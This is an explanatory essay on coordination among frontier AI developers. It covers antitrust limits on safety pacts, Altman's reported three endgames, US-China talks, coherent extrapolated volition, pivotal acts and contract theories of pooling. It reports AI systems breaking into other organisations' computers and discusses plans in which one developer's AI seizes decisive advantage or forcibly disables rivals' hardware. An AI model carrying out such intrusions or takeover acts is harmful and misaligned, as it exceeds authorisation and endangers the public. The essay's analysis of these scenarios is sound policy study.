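Rivals have found it easier to agree on general principles. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon went to Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, which they had helped to write, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). One principle is that developers and those who deploy AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles are not meant to shape future regulation, and it would be hard to show that a company had broken one.

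### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from making agreements at their customers' expense. Amodei's essay asked the US government to mediate cooperation on safety, or at least make it possible, through a standards body or legal waivers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some legal experts agree a coordinated pause could count as a restriction of output, which would violate the Sherman Act, a central US antitrust law.

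Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work, did not expect to need a waiver. He pointed out that airlines are allowed to share sensitive safety information, and that the Obama administration had said companies could share information to defend against cyberattacks. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would explicitly make such cooperation on AI safety easier.

Others suspect the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the two together could shield them from new competitors.

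*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, explains why both sides have a point. Companies in a price war would all be better off if they kept prices high, but customers gain because the companies fail to cooperate. When companies cut safety to get ahead, they may also all end up worse off, but the public loses too. An agreement to stop cutting safety can therefore benefit the public as well as the companies, unlike an agreement to keep prices high. Agreements to release models more slowly are difficult for regulators because they could both protect safety and keep prices high.

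The agreements that would improve safety most probably also carry the most legal risk. In Gan's model, agreeing on a pace reduced the danger far more than agreeing on a safety requirement. Sharing test methods looks much like what airlines already do, but agreeing on a pace looks much more like restricting output. A merger of the leading laboratories would go further, ending competition between them on price and quality as well as speed, and American law also prohibits mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

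### The three endings Altman described

In the week of 13 October 2026, Altman told OpenAI employees about three ways the AI race might end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the meeting and described the three endings as proposals the industry had discussed. The account comes from unnamed people who knew what he said and is not a published OpenAI policy.

| Ending | How it would work | What happens to the rivals |
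|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate | A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency audits the most powerful systems before release and controls the use of computing power | They keep competing, within limits |
| "Demis plan" | The main laboratories merge into one organisation modelled on CERN | They pool their development |
| "Eliezer plan" | One developer builds an AI that can improve itself, gains overwhelming economic power, and cuts its rivals off from AI chips | The winner shuts them out |

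Altman named the merger after Hassabis, and the last ending after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist. Infobae and Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) both report that he favoured the inspectorate. He called the takeover by one developer "terrible" and said he had included it only for completeness. OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to support.

Only the merger would fully pool development. It would remove the competitive pressure to release systems early, but unlike CERN, the merged laboratory would have to decide whose values to serve. Developers under an inspectorate could leave that question unresolved, and whichever had the best AI within the limits would keep an advantage.

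Altman's reported remark about not losing ground shows that developers who favor oversight can still be far from an agreement. OpenAI might sincerely want every laboratory to slow down but refuse to do so first. OpenAI's November proposal for capability thresholds does not bind its rivals, and neither will the policy framework for the pace of AI research that Anthropic, according to Huxiu, plans to produce by 15 January 2027.

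### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments began planning a dialogue on AI after Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary who led the American side, ruled out a pause on 8 September because "the Chinese won't pause". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) nevertheless argued that the talks could succeed without mutual trust, as long as both governments understood that an uncontrolled AI would threaten them. China's leaders, for instance, might worry that an American company would rush out a dangerous model and that the resulting chaos would weaken the Communist Party's hold on power.

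The report suggested five goals: an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on the pace of development, a commitment to publish research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by the two presidents about the danger of losing control of AI.

The September summit produced the plan for an incident channel but ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident and who would answer the line. The definition matters because an AI that escapes its developer's control and breaks into a foreign power station could look exactly like a deliberate attack.

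Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The two sides also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

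By early December, the dialogue had produced a plan for an incident channel, an understanding about military decisions, and a promise of further talks. The incident channel was the furthest along of the five results that the Center for American Progress had proposed. Bessent had hoped that the governments would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but the reports from Shenzhen do not mention such an agreement. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December.

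In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that even an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A joint laboratory would require far more trust than such a treaty.

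### Why some agreements are easier than others

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to develop AI carefully when they expect others to do the same. Two are high trust that the others will be careful and a large shared upside if everyone is. Two more are low exposure, meaning a careful company loses little if others cut corners, and low advantage, meaning a company gains little by cutting corners itself. The last is a shared downside, meaning everyone suffers if nobody is careful.

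An invented example shows how the factors combine. A developer gets 4 if everybody is careful and 1 if nobody is. It gets 3 if it cuts corners while the others are careful, and 0 if it is careful while they cut corners. If it believes the others will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 4p to it and cutting corners is worth 3p + (1 − p), so it should be careful if p is above 50%. Raising either payoff for being careful, or lowering either payoff for cutting corners, reduces the trust it needs.

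| Factor | Change in payoff | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 50% |
| Shared upside | Everyone careful: 5 instead of 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Careful alone: 0.5 instead of 0 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Cutting corners alone: 2 instead of 3 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Nobody careful: 0.5 instead of 1 | 33% |

If a developer could gain 10 by cutting corners alone, no amount of trust would be enough. A race for a decisive strategic advantage might be like this, so modest improvements in trust may achieve little between rivals who believe the winner will take everything.

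OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, gives examples of cooperation in other industries. A company gains little by ignoring the USB connector standard, because its product would not work with most devices. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American nuclear companies created and paid for a private regulator, because an accident at one company could damage public trust in all of them.

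The proposed standards body has a similar origin. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AIs had broken into other organisations' computers, and each company now has reason to fear the next accident at a rival. This shared risk may explain why the three laboratories have made as much progress as they have. Their main problem is that Meta and others could stay outside the body and release new models while its members wait for test results.

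An incident channel is easy to agree on because neither government loses much if the other fails to use it. Publishing safety research has a similar advantage. The Center for American Progress argues that it could benefit the United States even if China published nothing in return, since safer Chinese models would be less dangerous to Americans too. A pause is riskier because a country that stopped while the other continued might fall permanently behind. Bessent gave this risk as his reason for refusing.

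The promise in OpenAI's charter is the riskiest of all for the developer making it, because OpenAI would give up its chance of winning without any assurance about what the other developer would do next. The factors explain less about the 2023 merger talks, which began with a leadership crisis at one company.

Askell and colleagues wrote about cooperation on safety and did not propose pooled development. OpenAI's summary of their work says that developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete but by taking appropriate safety precautions". Pooled development needs more favourable conditions, because a company that has merged its laboratory with a rival's may no longer have researchers, models or customers to itself, whereas a company that leaves a standards body keeps all three. Google combined two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, but it already owned both, so neither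 had to trust a competitor.

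## What is wrong with one developer imposing its values?

A developer that expects to win may see no reason to share. If Calder is sure that happy minds are what matters, it could build its AI alone, gain a decisive strategic advantage, and fill the galaxies with such minds. This would be unilateral imposition, in which one developer uses its AI to settle the future by its own values without the agreement of others. Critics raise at least four objections. Because these rest on different premises, a developer might answer one and still face the others.

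### Nobody authorised the developer

Anyone who sets the terms on which everyone will live needs some authority from them, and building the most capable AI does not give a developer that authority. If both claims are true, Calder would wrong people even by imposing an excellent plan, much as a surgeon wrongs a patient by operating without consent, even if the operation succeeds. Yudkowsky writes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the programmers of a powerful AI "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

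Critics make similar complaints about much smaller decisions. After Amodei called for slower AI development, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked who should set the pace and whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to go public. If a company lacks the authority to set the pace of AI development, it has even less authority to decide what happens to the galaxies.

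Whether a developer needs such authority is open to dispute. The inventors of the printing press changed how everyone lives without asking permission. But people could ignore printed books, regulate them, or print replies. The objection to a developer imposing its values is strongest when the developer leaves others no such choices.

### A mistake could become permanent

Calder may be wrong about what is good, and a powerful AI could make that mistake permanent. The argument depends on both premises, because people can often correct a mistake that isn't permanent, for example by replacing the government that made it.

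Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Present-day values may look as misguided to later generations. These values are also hard to write down in full because, as Yudkowsky notes, human psychology contains hundreds of drives. An AI that faithfully served ten of them could disregard the rest, for instance by restricting people's liberty to protect them from harm.

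A developer's values may seem ordinary today, but that offers little reassurance, because they could diverge from other people's with further reflection. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People have done little moral reflection so far, and AI could let them do vastly more.

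A surprising number of people who read Forethought's drafts thought that even a global dictator might, under the right conditions, work out what is truly valuable and pursue it. That depends on what the dictator wants. If Calder wants to do whatever is best, it would drop its plan once its AI showed the plan was mistaken, but if it simply wants happy minds, no such discovery would change its behaviour.

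The objection also depends on how confident a developer is. Suppose Calder thinks its values have an 80% chance of being right, and counts a future in which it imposes them as worth 100 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. Imposing them has an expected value of 80. If a slower arrangement with room for correction would be worth 90 in either case, Calder should prefer that arrangement unless it is more than 90% confident in its values. A fanatical developer would not accept this argument, but everyone else would have more reason to stop it.

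### Rivals have reason to strike first

A developer's plan to impose its values can do harm before anyone has built the AI. If rivals learn of the plan, expect to lose badly, and can still do something about it, they have reason to race harder, sabotage the project or attack. Even a fanatical developer therefore has a selfish reason not to make such a plan.

Katzke and Futerman apply the argument to states. They think a state could pursue superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries did not understand the stakes, if it could keep the project secret, or if its adversaries believed they could win the race themselves. But the case for racing assumes that states understand the stakes, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. And if adversaries believed they could win, the state's own victory would be uncertain.

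An adversary might therefore attack data centres and chip factories early, hoping to keep the war limited. It might be more willing to do so if it could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, because it would expect milder retaliation than after a nuclear strike.

Calder may face this danger even if it doesn't plan to impose its values. Northgate can see Calder's progress more easily than its intentions, so a promise by Calder not to impose its values will reassure Northgate only if Northgate can check that Calder will keep it.

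### The losers could not leave

People under a government they hate can sometimes emigrate, resist it or outlast it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that dependence on human enforcers has always limited authoritarian governments, and that AI may remove this limit. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could also control every place people might flee to, including other star systems.

An arrangement is harder to justify if those who reject it cannot escape it. This objection holds even if Calder's values are right. Northgate's supporters could have no good reply to Calder's philosophy and still reasonably want somewhere to live by their own values.

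If Northgate won, it could answer much of this objection by letting Calder's supporters leave with a few million galaxies. But nobody would have authorised Northgate to set those terms, and it could take the galaxies back unless it gave up its advantage.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a superintelligence that would not simply serve its makers. He introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, which is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A has followed his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

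An AI could apply the same reasoning to harder questions. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

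Yudkowsky suggests weighing people's wishes by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons that nobody today could understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it might stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

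Yudkowsky soon came to see these rules about agreement as optional, because they might make the starting design too hard to change. He wanted the AI to predict what system humanity would choose, and then let that system replace it. Humanity's predicted wishes could also require the AI to shut itself down.

### Why include everyone?

Yudkowsky doesn't think programmers deserve extra votes, and he doubts their wisdom. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear ruining the future. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American in the same position. Telling him to follow the Quran would be useless, because he would refuse. They might instead tell him not to trust his present self and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky concludes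 that he should follow this advice himself.

He also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the starting design. If the AI served only its programmers, every faction would want to be the programmers. A faction would gain much less by seizing a project that already counted everyone equally.

Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure or with an average of the two. But both could accept an AI that worked out the answer from the evidence, especially before they knew what it would conclude. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether several cautious projects would still find something to fight over.

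The proposal counts only living humans. Arbital leaves out animals because humanity's predicted wishes could include them later, and because the animals' own predicted wishes might be horrifying. It acknowledges that the programmers could use the same reasoning to leave out everyone but themselves. The main difference is political, since living people can object, withdraw their support or start a fight. Infants and isolated tribes cannot do this, but Arbital would still include them because ignoring them would be unfair and because they will live in the future the AI shapes.

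Including everyone is also risky. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of humanity would care about others even after reflection, and that the other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create minds and torture them. He thought the programmers could keep an off switch but should never steer the outcome.

As a further check, Arbital suggests having the AI predict how the project's contributors would vote on the result. If they would reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any predicted wishes that would lead a person to disregard others if that person had the power to. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down. Either safeguard gives the makers back some of the control the proposal was meant to take from them.

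### How this differs from a bargain between developers

Developers who bargain start from what they want now and what each could get without a deal. Yudkowsky's proposal gives weight to neither.

| | Bargain between developers | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Whose wishes count | Those of the developers who sign | Those of every living person |
| Which wishes count | Their present aims | What they would want after learning and reflecting more |
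| What gives someone more influence | A better position without a deal | Stronger and clearer wishes |
| What happens where they disagree | The parties divide resources or influence | The AI leaves the question open |

The change could take away almost all of a developer's influence. In an evenly matched race, Calder had a 50% chance of deciding the whole future. If Calder has 1,000 members and each of the world's roughly eight billion people counts equally, its share of influence falls to about one eight-millionth. It would have no selfish reason to agree unless it expected most people to share its values after reflection.

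A commenter on Arbital argued that if the purpose is to prevent conflict, each person should have enough influence to have no reason to defect, and that equal weights would drastically reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. The commenter also doubted that equal weights for living people were an obvious point of agreement, since others might propose weighting people by current power or including everyone who has ever lived.

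Even if everyone counts equally, the result can depend on a disagreement point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a model in which people's views negotiate like parties in a parliament. In its original form, failed negotiations would give each participant an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2023. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. With heaven worth 1, everyone else values failed negotiations at

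0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

They would do better to let the 1% use every resource for something harmless but worthless, which has a value of 0, so a tiny group could take the entire future.

Coherent extrapolated volition deals better with the danger of a permanent mistake than with the developer's lack of authority. It could correct many of its makers' errors, but nobody outside the project would have agreed to let an AI act on a prediction of their wishes. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the programmers would still be the ones choosing to hand decisions to humanity.

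### Pivotal acts

Arbital considers coherent extrapolated volition far too difficult for anyone's first superintelligence. If AGI is 20 years away or less, it suggests that developers have the first such AI perform a fairly simple "pivotal act" and save extrapolated volition for a later one. A pivotal act is a drastic step that one group takes to end the danger, typically by stopping everyone else from building unsafe AI. Altman's "Eliezer plan" includes such a step, in which the winner cuts its rivals off from chips.

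Critch argued against planning such acts in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). The plans in question would use a safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, for example by hacking rivals, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or threatening them. Critch had often heard people defend this with a three-step argument:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
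2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

Critch accepts the premises, but amends the second to say that the world, not just the first group, would be letting the projects continue. He rejects the conclusion because the group does not have to act alone. Before it has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

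Merely intending to carry out a pivotal act may also do damage. A laboratory with this aim would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other organisations would avoid working with it, and its own staff would come to distrust each other as the team grew. Employees who left would tell rivals about the plan, and those rivals might fear for their physical safety and take more risks to win. If the laboratory built a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop it.

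Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy hardware by force in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but that AGI developers should not be the ones who plan to do it. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch recommends spreading the change across many people and institutions, which is harder to coordinate but should require less extreme risks.

Critics of this position are mostly more pessimistic about institutions. One commenter on Critch's first essay agreed that planning aggressive acts has serious downsides, but said that people consider them because they see no way to make bodies such as the United Nations care. "Humanity should do X", the commenter wrote, "is not a plan." A passage in *pivotal acts means something specific*, a LessWrong discussion, adds that people cannot tell from a general rule such as "heroism never makes a big difference"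 when they have met an exception. AGI has no close precedent, so the lack of a past pivotal act proves little.

Events since 2022 give some support to both sides. After the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, rival laboratories made progress on common standards, much as Critch would have hoped. But *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump still opposed a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

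The most defensible pivotal act would only gain time. If Northgate's AI disabled all other advanced chips for ten years and did nothing else, people could keep their governments and debate later what to do with the galaxies, which would make a permanent mistake much less likely. But rivals would still have a reason to strike first, and they would have to trust the owner of the only powerful AI to do nothing more.

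Amodei hopes to gain time by less drastic means, including placing outside evaluators in AI companies and agreed limits on the rate of progress. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to improve alignment.

### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic argues that the countries that build the most capable AI first will shape the rules for its use, so elected governments should lead. It wants the United States to tighten its chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The argument relies heavily on China's shortage of chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and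 2% in 2027.

A large lead might also make AI safer. If the United States and China were level, their companies would feel more pressure to skip tests, and their governments might hesitate to regulate. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions and still win, provided everyone's capabilities are public. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is well ahead.

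This is an argument for leading, and a leader need not impose its values. Anthropic describes a contest with no finish line, and China could keep its own government and AI. In January 2026, The Decoder reported Amodei's view that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic opponents. He was especially worried that military AI could leave too few "fingers on the button".

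The distinction becomes harder to maintain as the lead grows. Katzke and Futerman say that Amodei's earlier call for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI would give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a somewhat better model would lead to military dominance. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, it is unclear whether the United States would still control it.

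An elected government has a better claim to authority than a company does, but its voters cannot authorise it to decide for foreigners. Kumari notes that countries outside the US-China contest could lose influence over the rules for AI. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times described even Amodei's plan for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

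### Would someone worse win instead?

A developer may dislike imposing values on others and still fear that, if it holds back, a more ruthless rival will impose its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

This argument supports trying to win much more than it supports imposing one's values. Suppose Northgate has an even chance of winning a race, and values its own plan at 100, a fair division of the future at 80 and Calder's plan at 0.

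| What Northgate does | Expected value to Northgate |
|---|---|
| Withdraws and lets Calder impose its plan | 0 |
| Races, and imposes its own plan if it wins | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| Races, and shares fairly if it wins | 0.5 × 80 = 40 |

Northgate can get most of the benefit of racing without imposing its plan. It should share after winning if any objection to imposing the plan matters more to it than the remaining 10 points. If it could convince Calder in advance that it would share, Calder would also have less reason to attack.

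Calder can use the same argument about Northgate, and if both act on it, they race. The argument also assumes that somebody will win no matter what Northgate does, which would be false if both developers could be held back.

### Avoiding imposition without pooling

Someone can accept all the objections to imposition without favouring pooled development, since nobody could use a superintelligence to impose anything if none were built. Katzke and Futerman propose that states agree not to build one and verify each other's compliance. They argue this is feasible partly because inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI.

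A halt would favor Northgate over Calder, however, because the galaxies would stay empty while it lasted, which is much of what Northgate wants. Calder might accept a twenty-year pause but regard a permanent halt as a defeat.

Regulated competition could also keep one developer from imposing its values. OpenAI has proposed capability thresholds to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. It suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wants developers to show that they can monitor a model before they pass the first threshold. Altman has also said that no single laboratory or country should accumulate outsized power, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. If such limits held, Calder and Northgate could keep separate projects, and neither could dictate to the other. But a developer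 that secretly passed a threshold might gain the advantage that the limits were meant to prevent.

Developers that pool can still impose their values on everyone else. If Calder and Northgate built a joint system and divided the galaxies between them, they would no longer have much reason to fight each other. But nobody else would have authorised the division, both developers' values might be mistaken, and people who rejected both plans would have nowhere to go. A third developer that expected to be shut out would have as much reason to attack the joint project as to attack a project run by Calder alone.

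## Can pooling be justified to everyone it affects?

Calder and Northgate could both be happy with a pact that almost nobody else would accept. Whether they can justify it to other people depends partly on why they share. Calder might share because Northgate is powerful enough that refusing would mean a dangerous race. Or it might share because Northgate's members will have to live in whatever future AI creates and are therefore entitled to some say in it. While the two rivals are evenly matched, both reasons lead to similar terms.

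### Power and claims

Suppose both developers have linear utility, and a race has a 30% chance of killing everyone while a joint project has a 10% chance. If the race does not end in catastrophe, Calder has a 70% chance of winning everything. Racing is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the future to Calder and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to Northgate. The joint project is worth 0.9 in total, 0.2 more than racing. The Nash solution divides this gain equally, so Calder expects 0.59 and Northgate 0.31, or 66% and 34% of whatever the project yields.

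The two grounds for sharing come apart when Calder pulls ahead.

| Calder's position | Northgate's share, based on power | Northgate's share, based on equal claims |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of winning | 34% | 50% |
| 95% chance of winning | 15% | 50% |
| Certain to win, and able to take its time | 0% | 50% |

In the last case, no rival is hurrying Calder, so it can build its AI alone as safely as it could with a partner. Northgate has nothing left to offer Calder, so it gets nothing, although its members have as much at stake as before.

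Claims need not be equal, but one party's claim does not weaken just because another has acquired more chips. Claims could depend on need, contribution or the number of people represented. An even split would look unfair if Northgate represented a billion people and Calder a thousand.

Studies of ordinary moral judgement give some support to each side. Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, found that people take bargaining power into account when they judge what is right. But Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked participants about two bargains of the kind Nash's theory recommends. Over 80% called one of them immoral, and a plurality condemned the other. Neither finding settles which ground is correct.

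Four philosophical theories address when an agreement justifies its terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates contractarians such as David Gauthier, whose parties look after their own interests, from contractualists such as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, whose parties want to justify their rules to each other. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon offers a fourth theory, in which disagreement is a source of gains. We can test all four on one pact between Calder and Northgate. They will build a joint system that pursues a combination of their aims, they will divide the galaxies 66 to 34, and neither may withdraw once the system is running.

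### Gauthier: a bargain from a fair start

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to derive morality from rational bargaining. He wrote that a moral theory is useful only if each person's own reason endorses the duties it recommends (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*).

Gauthier does not accept every starting point, however. He imagines masters who force slaves to work. Both groups could gain if the masters stopped paying for guards and the slaves kept working in return for better treatment. But once the guards had gone, the former slaves would have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier therefore excludes from the starting point anything a party gains by making others worse off than they would have been without that party.

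Calder's 0.49 seems to break this rule, because it is a chance of shutting Northgate out. If Calder did not exist, Northgate could have had the galaxies to itself. Northgate's 0.21 breaks the rule for the same reason. If both set aside what they could take from each other, they start from roughly nothing. Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains, which for two parties matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, then gives each half. The joint objective would have to serve both developers well enough to deliver those gains. On Gauthier's view, neither would need a general right to leave, because it is rational to be the kind of agent that keeps fair agreements with others who are likely to keep them. A developer that had signed under threat would have no such reason to stay.

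This gives Calder a reason to bargain fairly only while it needs a willing partner. The slaves in Gauthier's story can hurt their masters by stopping work, but Northgate's engineers could not hurt Calder that way if Calder's AI did everything for it.

Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside an agreement based on mutual benefit. If AI took over most work, much of humanity could end up in the same position. A defender of the theory can reply that developers still depend on other people for chips, electricity and legal permission, so the public has something to bargain with. That is a reason to bargain before the dependence ends.

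### Rawls: a choice without knowing one's place

Rawls removes bargaining power altogether. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their talents, social position or beliefs about what makes a life good. Rawls argues that they would secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, then allow inequalities of wealth only where these do the most to benefit the worst-off.

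Suppose one plan gives 99% of people lives worth 100 and the other 1% lives worth 10, while a second plan gives everybody a life worth 80. Harsanyi thought a rational person behind the veil would choose the plan with the higher average, which is the first, at 99.1. Rawls's parties would choose the second, because they choose only once, for themselves and their descendants, and Rawls thinks they could not honestly promise to live with the worst outcome of the first. His argument is stronger when a machine might make the choice irreversible.

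The 66–34 pact fails Rawls's test because it leaves nothing for anyone else. People behind the veil of ignorance don't know whether they belong to Calder, Northgate or neither, so they would not let the joint system pursue the developers' own visions everywhere. They would want it to protect liberties and provide resources that people can use for many purposes. The developers could keep more than others only if this helped the worst-off, for instance by making the project safer. People behind the veil also don't know which community they would want to live in, so they would insist on a right to leave.

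Experiments suggest that the veil changes what people choose. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Participants who did not know their own position in the group chose to favour the worst-off member more often than those who knew it. But they were choosing how to share help in a small group, where much less is at stake than in dividing the galaxies.

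Rawls compares people's positions by goods that are useful for almost any plan of life, such as income and opportunities. This works less well for Calder and Northgate, because more resources help Calder fill a galaxy but do not compensate Northgate for a galaxy it wanted to leave empty. Rawls also designed his principles for a single society with moderately scarce resources, and he refused to extend his rule about the worst-off to the whole world.

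In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked what could keep a just arrangement stable among people who disagree deeply. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither could win, and either would have stopped once it was strong enough to suppress the other. Rawls calls this a modus vivendi, or truce. In an overlapping consensus, each group supports the terms for its own moral reasons, so a shift in power does not remove its support.

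The developers' pact is a truce if Calder would abandon it once certain of victory. Calder might have moral reasons to stay, such as the possibility that it is wrong about what makes minds happy. Rawls believed even a utilitarian could join an overlapping consensus, because liberal institutions are a workable approximation to what maximises welfare. That is plausible while nobody can calculate and enforce anything better, but if Calder had a superintelligence, it might believe it could do both. A truce can still be a useful beginning, since Rawls thought people who first accept terms out of weakness may come to value them for their own sake.

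### Muldoon: disagreement as a resource

In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* (2016), Muldoon argues that a social contract should make use of people's differences instead of hiding them. He says that people with different perspectives notice different problems and want different things, so they can divide their labour and trade, as countries with different strengths do. He thinks they should know who they are when they bargain, and revise the contract as they learn from each other's ways of living.

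Both developers gained from exchanging the Milky Way for the other galaxies only because their priorities differed. People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance could not choose this exchange directly, because they would not know how much they cared about the Milky Way. Rawls's best reply is that they could choose rules that let people trade later.

On Muldoon's view, the joint system should keep its objective open to revision, let groups settle many of their shares through trade, and leave room for communities to try different ways of living. A permanent objective would stop people from acting on what they learned. But bargaining favors powerful groups, so a group with little to trade gets little, however original its outlook. Diversity also does not help when one side most wants what the other most wants to prevent. Regular renegotiation gives weak groups another chance, provided nobody can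 use the gains from one round to dominate the next.

### Scanlon: terms nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a principle, we compare the strongest complaint any individual has against it with the strongest any individual would have against the alternatives. Many small complaints do not together outweigh a large one.

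One possible principle lets the two leading developers divide the future between them. An outsider can object to facing a 10% risk of death with no share in the benefits and no say in the decision. Calder's best objection to a more generous principle is that Calder would get fewer galaxies. The outsider's objection is much stronger, so the outsider can reasonably reject the pact.

Scanlon also excludes complaints that appeal only to how good or bad an outcome is in itself. Calder cannot object on behalf of happy minds that will never exist, because their absence is not bad for anybody. Northgate cannot object to others filling an empty galaxy unless doing so harms someone. Members of both can object to being killed, silenced or forced into a way of life they reject. Scanlon's theory therefore protects the people in both organisations but gives little weight to their competing visions of the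 future.

Calder would consider this a serious defect, and the philosopher Derek Parfit also urged Scanlon to drop the restriction. But Scanlon is describing what people owe to each other, and he thinks such values can give people reasons without giving them grounds for complaint.

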